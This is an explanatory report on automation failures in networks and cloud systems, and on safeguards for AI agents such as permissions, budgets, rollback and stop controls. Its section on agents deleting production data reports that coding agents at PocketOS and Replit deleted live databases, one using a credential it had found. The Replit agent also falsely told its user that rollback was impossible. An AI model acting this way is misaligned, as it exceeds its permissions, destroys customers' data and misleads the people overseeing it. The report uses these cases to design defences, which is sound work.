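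Coordination is harder when the programs come from different companies. Open radio networks let operators install control programs from many suppliers, who don't disclose how their programs work, so the coordinator has to intercept commands on their way to the equipment. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) describes a check that compares each new command with recent ones, using a list of settings that influence each other. The check can't flag a conflict between two settings if nobody has recorded that they interact. Wadud and colleagues found little research on implicit conflicts, or on checking whether a resolution had worked.

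### Failures that outlast their cause

The collapse of EC2's leases continued for nearly two hours after DynamoDB had recovered, and ended only because engineers intervened. Researchers call a failure metastable when a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state and the system's own reactions keep it there. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a survey of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations and reports that retries helped sustain more than half of them. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable.

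In a simple model by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a server can answer 35 requests per time step, and 30 arrive. Clients resend a request every four steps until they get an answer. A short surge in demand may leave more than 140 requests in the queue, which is four steps' work. Each new request then waits more than four steps, so its client sends it again. Although demand has returned to 30 requests per step, the server now receives at least 60. The queue keeps growing, and the server spends much of its time on requests it has already answered.

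Operators usually respond by turning clients away or restarting the system. In the model, making clients wait longer after each failed attempt prevents the failure. Putting retries in a separate queue and answering original requests first works better, because clients don't have to wait longer between attempts.

Overload is only one way automatic repairs can interfere with each other. At a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, a program kept a minimum number of servers active by monitoring their heartbeats. When a server's heartbeat stopped, the program put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Some servers crashed, and the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats too. The program put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to wake, so even fewer servers shared the load. The replacements then became overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept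 swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a replacement that differs only in its timing. It wakes new servers immediately but delays each sleep command for longer than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, a server stays on for more than 70 seconds after missing its heartbeat. They proved that the number of active servers then recovers and stays recovered, provided the crashes eventually end and servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough are active. The drawback is that a malfunctioning server that is still running keeps serving customers during the delay.

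### How well AI agents repair faults

Ordinary repair scripts handle unforeseen faults poorly. *From Automated to Autonomous*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in network management, compares an agent with a script on three faults in a mobile network's core. The paper reports that the script spent time on irrelevant checks and then stopped to wait for a person.

An agent that improvises repairs can also damage healthy services. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) measures both recovery and damage in 500 trials across five fault scenarios. A language model that acted directly restored the system in 64% of trials, about as often as fixed rules did (66%), but it degraded 25.6% of healthy services, compared with 19.8% for the rules. Restricting the model to a set list of actions reduced that figure to 14.2%. The paper's own system, GuardedAct, also tests each repair in a sandbox first.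 It restored the system in 87.4% of trials and degraded 5.2% of healthy services.

This is good evidence for rehearsing repairs, but the test could miss the failures this section has described. It counts a service as healthy after three good checks ten seconds apart. A network whose phones move between cells A and B every five minutes could pass between moves, and so could a server cluster during a stable half-minute. Rolling back a repair wasn't dependable either. It worked 90% of the time with GuardedAct and 55% with the unguarded model.

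Conventional software does well on narrower problems. *Astragalus* (2026) describes a tool that repaired over 97.5% of the errors that researchers had planted in the configurations of production networks. The repairs took an average of 6.93 seconds. Planted errors may be easier to find than those that cause real outages, so this rate doesn't predict how well the tool would work during an incident.

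### When AI agents undo each other's work

Suppose the company with the unused storage has a second agent, whose job is to keep two copies of every file. The first agent deletes the extra copies to lower the bill, and the second agent recreates them. Both follow their instructions, and the company pays for the copying every night.

Janz and colleagues address this problem for network agents in an Internet-Draft from June 2026, a working document with no standing as a standard. They argue that agents come into conflict through their actions, so an agent that only reads and reports can cause one only through the agents it informs. They sort conflicts into five types, shown here with invented storage equivalents:

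| Type | Network example | Storage equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One goal limits a cell to under 5 megabits per second, another requires over 8 | Delete all files after a year; keep invoices for seven |
| Soft contradiction | More bandwidth, lower cost | Faster disks, smaller bill |
| Action and ordering | Two agents change the same device, and the order matters | One agent deletes a disk while another is copying it |
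| Impact | A power-saving feature cancels an antenna change that improved coverage | One agent moves files to slow storage, so another makes its own fast copies |
| Goal against fixed setting | An agent's policy clashes with an engineer's manual configuration | An agent tries to delete files that a lawyer has marked for keeping |

A supervisor can find the first type by reading the instructions. Soft contradictions and impact conflicts often appear only when the agents run, and the draft warns that a system built only to check instructions is weakest against them. It recommends three layers: rules that limit what any agent may do, a decision method such as priority or negotiation to settle disputes within those limits, and a test of the chosen action on a digital twin before it is carried out. If a conflict still occurs, the system returns to a known good configuration and calls an operator.

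The draft makes six recommendations for a proposed standard for AI agents that manage networks. The proposal defines an interface through which agents communicate, but barely covers conflicts between them. Janz and colleagues want it to adopt their list of conflict types, use the interface to detect and resolve conflicts, and treat conflicts within one part of a network separately from those between parts. They would start with a few methods, mainly priorities, weighted goals, negotiation and rules. They also recommend using ETSI's vocabulary and placing each agent inside a management domain, a part of the network where one authority holds the official record of its state.

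The draft contains no experiments, so we don't know how well the layers would work together. The management domain is its most useful idea for other kinds of agent. The company could route every storage change, including those made by people and scripts, through one service that holds the inventory. That service could lock a disk while one agent works on it, and refuse a deletion if the disk has changed since the agent looked. The AWS outage shows why the service has to check for changes as part of the deletion itself. An agent that checks its list at nine and deletes the disks at noon may be relying on an outdated check, as Enactor A did.

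The same order of operations also applies to AI agents. For example, an agent moving files should make and test the new copy before deleting the old one, much as the redesigned server manager wakes a replacement first.

Retries need limits that agents can't override. An agent that gets an error often tries again or looks for another way to do the job, and hundreds of agents doing so could keep a shared database overloaded long after the original fault. The database, or the tool agents use to reach it, can enforce longer waits between retries and handle first attempts before repeated ones.

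Detecting indirect conflicts is harder. Radio engineers can list the few settings that move a cell boundary, but nobody has such a list for everything an office agent might do, and two agents may affect each other through a budget, a customer or a colleague's inbox. Negotiation between agents might uncover some of these links, but according to the draft, anyone who can influence the preferences or arguments that agents exchange could steer the outcome. The draft covers only agents that fail to coordinate, and agents that coordinate without permission are a separate problem.

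## Limiting, undoing and stopping automated changes

Some bad changes will get past every check and coordinator. The damage they do depends largely on how far they have spread before somebody notices, and on whether engineers can still reach the equipment to reverse them.

### Spreading changes slowly

In a staged rollout, software applies a change to a small part of the network, waits, and continues only if the measurements there stay normal. Suppose an operator has 1,000 routers and changes 1, then 10 more, then 100 more, then the rest, with an hour between stages. A fault that appears within the first hour affects one router, but one that takes two and a half hours to appear will have reached 111 by then.

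The Register (2016) reports that Google engineers changed a setting on one group of switches, and by human error the change also went to switches of another type, which began to drop traffic. Automated monitoring detected the loss and stopped the change from spreading further. But other monitoring signals contradicted each other, so engineers took longer to identify the switches with the wrong setting.

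A staged rollout can catch only the faults that occur during it. In May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within its quota. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google rolled out the new code region by region, but that the code never ran during the rollout. In June, an automated update supplied invalid quota data, which the code could not handle properly. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that this caused a worldwide crash loop. The quota data was not released in stages, and a copy of Google's report, posted on Ventrata's status page, explains that such data reaches every region almost instantly.

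Caps limit the damage even before anyone detects a fault. A rate cap restricts how many changes software may make in a given time. If a program may restart five devices a minute and engineers need 20 minutes to notice a problem and stop the program, it can wrongly restart at most 100 devices. A scope cap restricts how much of the network the software may affect at once, for example one site. AWS's planned limit on how much capacity its health checks can remove is a scope cap.

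Caps also slow down urgent work. At five devices a minute, installing a security fix on 1,000 routers takes three hours and 20 minutes. Operators therefore need a way to raise a cap in an emergency, and that override needs protection against misuse.

### Google's maintenance software and fail static

Google runs the software that controls its network as ordinary jobs on its servers. Programs called cluster managers assign jobs to machines, and each site has several independent managers so that one can fail without harm. Before maintenance, an automated system has the managers move or stop the affected jobs.

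On 2 June 2019, this automation stopped network control jobs at several sites during maintenance meant for one. Google Cloud (2019) traces this to two wrong settings and a bug. Engineers had set the control jobs to stop rather than move during maintenance, and marked their cluster managers as eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug let the automation shut down several clusters at once, even in different places. The automation listed clusters to stop at the first site, but those clusters also contained control jobs for other sites.

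Google had designed its network to fail static, which means that routers keep using their last known good settings if the network loses its control software. A router can do this because it needs only its forwarding table to forward packets. The table gradually goes out of date, so the router can't find a way around a cable that breaks later, but most traffic still arrives.

Here the arrangement worked for only a few minutes. Then BGP routes between some of the sites disappeared, and the affected regions lost the use of more than half of their network capacity, according to Google Cloud's first account.

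| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:45 | Maintenance starts at one site and stops control jobs at several |
| 11:47–11:49 | Customers begin to lose traffic |
| 13:01 | Engineers have found the cause and halt the maintenance software |
| 14:03 | Rebuilt configuration begins to roll out |
| 15:19 | Network capacity begins to return |
| 16:10 | Full service |

(Elsewhere in the same report, the first packet loss comes at 11:38, seven minutes before the maintenance that caused it.)

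Google's engineers received an alert within two minutes of the failure, but their diagnostic tools had to compete with other traffic on the congested network. The company's backup plans included sending engineers to specially protected buildings, which took time. Engineers halted the faulty software at 13:01, but this didn't restore the network. Every copy of the control software had been stopped in several places, so its configuration data was gone and engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it.

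One safeguard then delayed recovery. Cloud VPN, Google's service for private connections, had entered a state designed to protect existing connections from potentially incorrect changes. In three regions, engineers had to take it out of that state manually, and connections there returned 20 minutes after the rest of the network.

Failing static worked much better at Cloud Endpoints, which manages access to customers' programs. For two days, half of attempts to send it new settings failed. Existing services kept running on their old settings throughout. New ones returned errors, unless the customer had chosen to let requests through when the access check was unavailable.

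The arrangement has to last as long as a repair takes. Google promised to make it last longer, and to store the control software's configuration so that a restart wouldn't require rebuilding it. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, later had the same problem when Google suspended its account. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* reports that customers' programs stayed up for around 15 minutes, until stored settings began to expire. Railway claims that Google took nearly an hour to engage. Programs that Railway ran on other clouds also failed, because the software that managed their network connections depended on Google.

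Google also promised in 2019 to make its cluster managers reject requests to stop jobs at several sites, "regardless of origin". On 16 May 2024 it had a very similar accident. According to Hale's *Google Cloud has just knocked a load of customers offline*, automation meant to shut down one unused network control component at a single location affected around 40. The incident lasted two hours and 48 minutes and disrupted 33 services. New virtual machines started without a network connection, and machines that moved or restarted lost theirs. This suggests that machines left alone could often keep using their old settings. The *Incident Review* (2024) by GitLab, an affected customer, concludes that there was nothing to do but wait.

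*Google Cloud shows it can break things for lots of customers* reports that Google switched the tool off "until appropriate safeguards are put in place". The company had set out in 2019 to eliminate this whole class of failures. Its new check in the cluster managers could only stop requests that went through them, so the 2024 tool may have bypassed them, or the fix may have been incomplete.

### Returning to an earlier state

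A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, and a rollback restores that copy. Device configurations are small text files, so software can easily save one before every change. Databases are harder to roll back because people keep changing the data after the snapshot. If a shop takes a snapshot at 10:00 and an agent damages the database at 10:50, restoring the snapshot loses 50 minutes of orders unless the shop has recorded them separately.

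Suppose instead that an engineer changes a filter on a router 300 kilometres away and accidentally blocks the management connection. The saved configuration is still on the router, but the engineer can't tell the router to use it.

NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, has an optional feature for this called confirmed commit. The router applies the new configuration and starts a timer, set to ten minutes by default. The change becomes permanent if a confirmation arrives in time; otherwise, the router automatically restores the earlier configuration. In the basic form, it also restores the earlier configuration if the session that made the change drops before the confirmation arrives. The engineer with the blocked connection can wait and log in again.

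The protection depends on how well the change is tested before it is confirmed. A script that confirms as soon as it can reconnect would approve a filter that left management access open but dropped all customer traffic. A ten-minute timer also gives no protection against a fault that appears after 15 minutes. When a change spans several routers, one of them may revert while the others keep the new settings, so the software should confirm only after it has tested them all together.

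### AT&T's protective shutdown

A protective shutdown is an automatic disconnection meant to keep a fault from spreading. It is clearly the right response when the alternative is physical damage such as ruined disks, which would be worse than hours without storage. In July 2026, a data hall that Google uses in Europe lost its cooling, and six storage clusters shut down automatically because of the heat. Google Cloud (2026) reports that cooling returned at 21:05 and all six clusters were healthy by 23:55. Some customers' servers did not recover until the next morning.

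AT&T's shutdown on 22 February 2024 is harder to defend. *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), by the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, describes the sequence. At 2:42 a.m. Central time, an employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the mobile network without the peer review that AT&T's procedures required. Equipment further along lacked the controls to contain the error and passed it on. At 2:45, the network entered "protect mode" and cut off all voice and 5G data processing from the radio towers.

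Every phone lost its registration, the record it needs to get service from the network. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to the 911 emergency number.

A phone without service can normally make emergency calls through any network it can find. During this outage, a phone that attached to another company's tower could reach 911, but one that attached to an AT&T tower could not, because AT&T's towers were still transmitting while the network behind them couldn't carry calls. If the towers had stopped transmitting, more phones would probably have tried a competitor's tower. AT&T's 4G network could still broadcast public emergency alerts, so a phone could receive an alert even when it couldn't call 911.

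AT&T needed close to two hours to roll back the change. By then there was a second problem, because all the phones were trying to register again at the same time. Even spread over a full hour, 125 million registrations come to about 35,000 a second. The registration systems were overloaded, and engineers had to cut off access to some of them and restart others. AT&T gave priority to the devices of police, fire and ambulance services, and restored their part of the network by 5:00 a.m. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but some 911 calls kept failing into the afternoon.

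If the change had allowed for a ten-minute confirmed commit, the rollback would have removed the faulty equipment at about 2:52 instead of after nearly two hours. It would not have prevented the flood of registrations, because the phones had already lost service at 2:45. Operators can handle such a flood by reconnecting phones in groups or by building registration systems with much more capacity. The FCC found that AT&T had set up protect mode without preparing for the congestion that would follow it.

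The shutdown's benefits are unknown because nobody has published an estimate of what would have happened without it. The FCC concluded that proper controls on the downstream equipment would have prevented the outage. Within 48 hours, AT&T had searched its network for other equipment without those controls and added them. It also changed its procedures so that maintenance can't start until a peer review is confirmed. Nine months later, the FCC's notice to the industry, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), listed the practices that could have helped, including a written plan for backing out of each change, and all of them had existed for almost a decade or more.

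### Many routers with the same limit

On 8 November 2023, the Australian operator Optus lost its network because of protective settings that make sense on a single router. Routers have limited memory and processing power, so manufacturers set a default limit on how much routing information they will accept. About 90 routers isolated themselves to avoid an overload, according to an Optus submission quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*.

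If one router disconnects itself, others can usually carry its traffic. At Optus, a burst of routing changes spread through several layers of the network and pushed all these routers past their limits at the same time. Optus's then chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, told a Senate inquiry that an upgrade at its parent company, Singtel, had triggered the outage but that the routers were the root cause. The Conversation's *Optus has revealed the cause of the major outage* reports that more than 10 million customers lost service, Melbourne's trains stopped, and small businesses couldn't take card payments.

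Rollback didn't help, because the trigger came from outside. Engineers undid Optus's own recent changes and looked for signs of an attack before they found the cause, according to Hackaday's *Australia's Second Largest Telco Went Dark, And Chaos Reigned* (2023). They then had to restart about 100 devices at 14 locations manually, according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. Routing data had begun to surge at around 4 a.m., by Gregory's account, and the network was largely back by 4 p.m.

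Many routers can respond to excess routes without disconnecting, either by logging a warning or by refusing the surplus and keeping the routes they have. Either response might have kept Optus's routers connected, though a router that only logs a warning can still run out of memory and crash. Optus instead reconfigured its gateway routers so that large routing changes no longer spread into its network.

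Facebook had run into the same weakness two years earlier, in the DNS servers at its smaller sites. If a site loses contact with the main data centres, its DNS servers withdraw their BGP routes, because the site is presumed faulty and another one should answer instead. On 4 October 2021, every site lost contact at once. All the DNS servers withdrew their routes, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook, even though the servers still worked.

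In both cases each device reacted to its own condition and had no information about how many others had already disconnected. A cap on how many devices can disconnect would address this. For example, the last few DNS sites could stay reachable whatever their own tests show. An answer from a server that may be faulty is often better than no answer, although in the DNS case it would have led users to data centres that were cut off.

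### When the repair tools fail too

The outage at Facebook began during routine maintenance on the company's backbone, the private network that links its data centres. Someone issued a command meant to measure spare capacity, and it took down every backbone connection. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands failed to block this one because of a bug.

Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the out-of-band access meant for this situation was down as well. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had also stopped working, because they needed DNS. The company sent people to the buildings, where strong physical security kept them out for a while. The routers were also deliberately hard to modify, even with physical access.

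Facebook argues in its account that such security is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That may well be right, but the slow part was getting authorised staff in, and a company can rehearse that without weakening its security.

A second network needs its own power, names, addresses and login system, or it can fail along with the first. The management network at Rogers, a Canadian operator, depended on the network it was supposed to repair. Google's cooling failure in July 2026 also affected its out-of-band equipment. According to Google Cloud (2026), a technician had to come on site to restore the console servers, which give engineers a direct connection to other devices, before the network had fully recovered.

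When Facebook's backbone came back, engineers restored the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of users could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The company had practised for this in "storm" exercises, which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and it recovered without another major failure, although it had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone. Optus had less practice than Facebook. iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reports that the company had rehearsed losing Western Australia but had no plan for losing its whole network.

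### AI agents that deleted production data

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with one command, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The database was on a volume, a disk rented from Railway, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

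According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting the volume. It used a token, a kind of password for software, that it had found, and the company hadn't realised the token could authorise the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about such details because some come from the chatbot's own explanation.

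Abdelwahab, who works for the hosting company, Railway, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and sent its command straight to an old interface meant for scripts. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions through the older interface were immediate. Railway recovered the data anyway, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48 hours now apply to both routes.

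The company knew about the gap. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion through this interface was permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the recovery window covered only the website. People had presumably accepted the difference because scripts usually delete what the people who wrote them meant to delete. An agent that improvises may run a delete command that nobody has thought about beforehand.

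A similar case had occurred at Replit, a company whose agent writes and runs software for customers. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes, then told him that rollback was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones. In October, Palmer (2025) announced that Replit would keep deleted databases for seven days.

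These cases show where existing safeguards were missing, though not how often agents do such damage. They also show that an agent's belief that a change can't be undone is a poor reason to give up trying to undo it.

### Permissions, budgets and records for agents

The agent at PocketOS got past Railway's protections because they were in the website, which the agent didn't use. Google's 2019 plan to reject dangerous requests regardless of origin applies just as well to agents. The service that deletes a disk should enforce the limit, whichever password is used for the request.

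An agent's permissions should match its task. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a complaint on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's own agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, replaced the database and deleted the disk that held its data. If this single user's account is accurate, a simple remedy would be to give the agent read-only access, which is enough to analyse an error. The agent could then suggest the deletion but not carry it out.

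Narrow permissions work only if the agent can't also get broader ones. The token at PocketOS was valid for the whole account and had no early expiry date. daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, a summary of Railway's post, reports that Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and consent for a limited scope. Customers would also have to remove the old tokens from their machines, which is tedious and easy to forget.

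An action budget caps what agents can do. The company with the unused storage could allow each agent 20 deletions a night. An agent wrongly removing 212 disks would then need 11 nights, which would give somebody ten days to notice. But PocketOS lost its database to one deletion, so a budget that only counts actions would not have prevented this. The budget should also measure what an action puts at risk, for instance by counting an empty disk as one unit and a disk in use as the entire night's allowance. It should also apply to the storage as a whole, since a hundred agents with 20 deletions each could remove 2,000 disks a night.

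Staged rollout can also be used for AI agents when they repeat the same action many times. For example, an agent can archive five disks, wait for a day's normal work to run without errors, and then continue. A one-off job, such as repairing a live database, can't be staged this way unless the agent tries the repair on a copy first.

Recording the earlier state of settings is straightforward, and the tool should do it so that the agent can't skip the step. For data, the copy must survive the command that deletes the original. PocketOS's attached backups were deleted with the original data, but a copy in a separate account that the agent had no credentials for would have survived.

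The undo period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a mistake. If an agent deletes a disk at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. Seven days covers the weekend, but neither period is long enough for disks that the company selected because nobody had read them for 90 days. Their owners may not miss them until the end of the quarter. The company could move such disks to cheap, slow storage for another 90 days, though it would save less money. If the law requires the company to erase personal data by a deadline, it will have less freedom to wait.

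Confirmed commit can also work for agents, provided that something other than the agent sends the confirmation. An agent's confirmation of its own change shows only that the agent is still running, whereas a network script that reconnects at least shows that the connection works. For storage, the software could detach the disks, run the nightly reports and a test restore from backup, and automatically reattach the disks unless both succeed.

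### Stopping an agent

Typing "stop" into an agent's instructions works only if the agent complies. A dependable stop removes something the agent needs, such as its process or its credentials. Revoking one credential may not be enough if the agent has found another, as happened at PocketOS. The alternative is a protective shutdown, in which the storage service temporarily rejects all changes, including legitimate ones by employees.

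The stop also has to cover anything the agent has scheduled or started. Otherwise, a script scheduled for midnight will still run, and other agents may continue working. A supervisor needs a list of these scripts and agents, compiled by the systems that run them.

A stop control is less useful when damage happens quickly. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and hardly anyone could read an alarm, understand it and press a button in that time. Protection against such sudden damage has to come from limits and delayed deletion. A stop control is more useful against an agent that makes hundreds of small mistakes over an afternoon.

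Failing static does not transfer well to AI agents. A router that loses its control software can keep using the decisions stored in its forwarding table, but an agent has to make a new decision at every step. The nearest equivalent for an agent that loses contact with its supervisor is to leave existing systems running and make no further changes. The storage agent would only miss a night's savings, but for an agent that answers urgent messages from patients, halting is itself an outage. The clinic should decide in advance who takes over, and patients should be able to tell when nobody is answering, which AT&T's phones could not detect.

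Permissions that expire after 15 minutes unless the supervisor renews them would produce the halt automatically. But if the renewal service fails, every agent stops, and when it returns they may all request new permissions at once, much as AT&T's phones did. Spreading the expiry times and limiting the rate of renewals would help.

Engineers must be able to reach the stop control even when the agent has broken something important. If the agent manages the company's login system and locks everyone out, a stop button behind that login is useless. The control needs separate credentials and must run on equipment that no agent administers, and staff should practise using it with the normal login switched off. Railway lost its controls when Google suspended its account, so a second account with the same cloud provider may not be separate enough.

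### Actions that have no undo

Restoring AT&T's configuration did not help the people whose 911 calls had failed. AI agents can also take actions with consequences that a company can't undo by rolling back its systems.

| Action by an agent | Why rollback fails | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an email to customers | People have read it | Hold outgoing mail for ten minutes; cap the number of recipients |
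| Publishes a password | Anyone may have copied it | Change the password everywhere, which makes the copy worthless |
| Publishes customers' medical records | Nobody can make them secret again | Keep the records out of the agent's reach |
| Pays the wrong supplier | The supplier may refuse to return the money | Limit daily payments; release them in batches after a check |
| Permanently deletes the only copy | Nothing remains to restore | Allow the agent to archive but not to erase |

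Several of these replacements make an irreversible action reversible for a short time. For example, an email held in a queue can still be cancelled. The delay matters little for a newsletter but defeats the purpose of an emergency warning. Other actions, such as publishing medical records, do immediate harm that nothing done later can make up for. The only dependable way to limit these is to withhold the ability to take them or to require someone's agreement first.

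When prevention fails, the company has to find and help the people affected, which requires a complete record of what happened. Optus at first reported 228 failed calls to Australia's emergency number, made 228 welfare checks and told the Senate committee that all the callers were okay. According to the Parliament of Australia, nearly eleven weeks after the outage Optus found another 2,468 phone numbers whose emergency calls had gone unanswered. It had missed them because somebody had searched the call records with the wrong parameter.

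## Deciding when automation may act without approval

An operator loses most of automation's speed if a person must approve every automated change, but depends entirely on checks, caps and rollback if nobody approves any. Most operators choose something in between, and the telecom industry has a scale for describing these choices.

### Six levels of autonomy

TM Forum (2019) proposed a single classification for network automation because every company was using its own. The scale runs from 0 to 5, like the one for self-driving cars. The definitions below follow TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024).

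| Level | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring | Carry out every change |
| 1, assisted | Runs specific repetitive subtasks that someone set up beforehand | Analyse problems and decide what to do |
| 2, partial | Runs control loops for certain equipment, under certain conditions, by fixed rules | Write the rules and deal with everything outside them |
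| 3, conditional | Senses changes and adjusts some parts of the network, under policies that engineers can reprogram | Oversee the decisions and set the goals |
| 4, high | Analyses, decides and acts across several parts of the network, often on the basis of predictions | Help set the goals and deal with exceptions |
| 5, full | Runs every service throughout its life, in all parts of the network | Supervise if they want to |

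3GPP has a matching scale. *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, iTecSpec's copy of part of the 3GPP standard, divides the work into execution, awareness, analysis, decision and intent handling. For each level, it specifies whether people, software or both do each kind of work.

The biggest change comes between Levels 3 and 4, when software goes from helping people decide to deciding by itself, and routine approval disappears. People still have a say in the goals until Level 5, where the system sets its own, according to Telecoms Tech News (2026). For fault management, iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level* describes Level 5 software that works without any control information from people. The stadium's operator probably wouldn't want that for emergency calls.

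### Where operators stand in 2026

An autonomy level applies to one job in one part of the network. TM Forum calls this combination a scenario and gives fault management in the radio network as an example. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) breaks each operational process into sub-processes and tasks and sets criteria for scoring the tasks.

NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, passed such an assessment in June 2026 with its supplier Ericsson. Certain weather conditions bend radio signals and disrupt its fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the disruption, finds the cause, applies a fix and rolls it back if necessary. Telecoms Tech News reports that the system got the top score in all eight areas assessed, which made it Level 4.0 for that scenario. Ericsson's claim that nobody needs to intervene covers only the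 "standard operational flow", so it matters how often something non-standard happens.

By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. Operators are much less advanced overall. Telecoms Tech News reports that TM Forum places most of them between Levels 2 and 3, the same range a TM Forum report on Nokia's website gave in late 2024. Telecoms Tech News also cites an undated survey in which 21% of respondents put themselves at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. In NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organisations placed themselves between Levels 1 and 3.

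Most of these figures are self-assessments. Bain, a consultancy that works with TM Forum, reports that 45 operators have used the forum's self-assessment tool since 2024. An operator that has promised its investors Level 4 has a reason to score itself generously. Averaging a whole company into one number is a more basic problem, because the company may have excellent automation for radio faults and almost none for billing.

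### What a single level hides

Zhang and colleagues object that it is hard to assign even one system to a single level, because it can be advanced in some abilities and basic in others. They profile systems on five scales: how a system makes decisions, how it adapts, what it knows, how people and other systems communicate with it, and how much authority it has. In their view, TM Forum's levels are mainly a rough measure of authority.

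Three of their examples show the problem:

| System | How it decides | What it knows | How people use it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm system based on SNMP | Fixed thresholds | Measurements and current alarms | Management tools | Inform or propose |
| Google's B4 traffic controller | Optimisation towards stated goals | A model of the network | Management tools | Handle routine work within limits |
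| Language model that drafts changes | Patterns learned from data | Documents, past incidents and other outside sources | Conversation | Inform or propose |

The language model belongs at the bottom of the ladder with the alarm system if the ladder measures authority, but at the top, above Google's B4 controller, if it measures knowledge. The model's wide knowledge does not show that it can be trusted to make a change. B4 has moved Google's traffic for years and needs only information about the traffic it steers, so its narrow knowledge is no reason to take away its authority.

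Zhang and colleagues therefore want each increase in authority to be backed by evidence about the other four scales for that particular work. They add that rollback and similar safeguards limit the damage from a bad decision but can't make up for a system that doesn't understand the network. The scheme gives no formula for turning a profile into a permission, so somebody still has to judge what a given profile permits.

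### What Deutsche Telekom leaves to people

Deutsche Telekom has gone further than most operators in letting a language-model agent change a live network. Its RAN Guardian agent, built on Google's Gemini models, looks after its German radio network during large public events. Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports that the agent triggered more than 100 repairs by itself at Christmas markets in its first month.

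Each of the three steps has its own agent. As Geelen described at the launch, the first searches public websites and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. The second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd and recommends measures if they can't. The third carries out the measures, for example by shifting capacity, and records the results. During the Carnival season of February 2026, the system checked 611 mobile sites around some 130 events. Only five sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted those.

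Deutsche Telekom limits the actions its AI agents can choose. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025) reports that Ahmed Hafez, who is responsible for AI in the company's networks, told an industry forum that agents get a finite list of actions, all of them safe. He added that people review what the agents did and can stop them at any time. Most decisions no longer need prior approval. The list makes this reasonable, but permitted actions can still cause problems, since the two control loops that kept moving 30 phones between cells also used only permitted actions.

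People still approve the changes that could do the most harm. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that the company still requires human approval for critical changes as it extends automation to the rest of the network. It also sells this arrangement to business customers for their own agents. In *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (Deutsche Telekom, 2026), two of the company's managers describe a platform that rates each action by risk and can send the most critical ones to a person every time.

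Philippe Ensarguet, software chief at the French operator Orange, describes the path to autonomy differently in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026). In his account, software first assists people, then recommends actions, then acts within set boundaries, and finally coordinates work across the whole network. Operators have to earn trust at each step.

Most companies use some of each approach, but the two rely on different evidence. Deutsche Telekom's rule depends on how much damage an action could do, while Orange's depends on how well the automation has performed so far. A Canadian operator had already built the second approach into an algorithm, with very bad results.

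### The Rogers outage of July 2022

Rogers provides mobile and fixed-line services across Canada. In 2022 both ran over one core network, which Rogers was upgrading in seven phases. The fullest account of what happened is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an expert report for Canada's telecoms regulator. Many passages in the published version are blacked out.

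Rogers initially rated the upgrade high risk. The company's risk algorithm lowered the rating of later changes when earlier ones succeeded. The first five phases went well, so the rating fell to medium and then, for the sixth phase, to low. The low rating meant that engineers didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior staff.

At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time on 8 July, engineers began the sixth phase by deleting a filter from a distribution router to tidy up its configuration. Distribution routers connect the parts of the network that serve customers to the core. The filter had controlled which BGP routes passed into OSPF, a protocol that Rogers's routers used among themselves. Without it, the distribution routers sent the core routers far more routes than they could hold.

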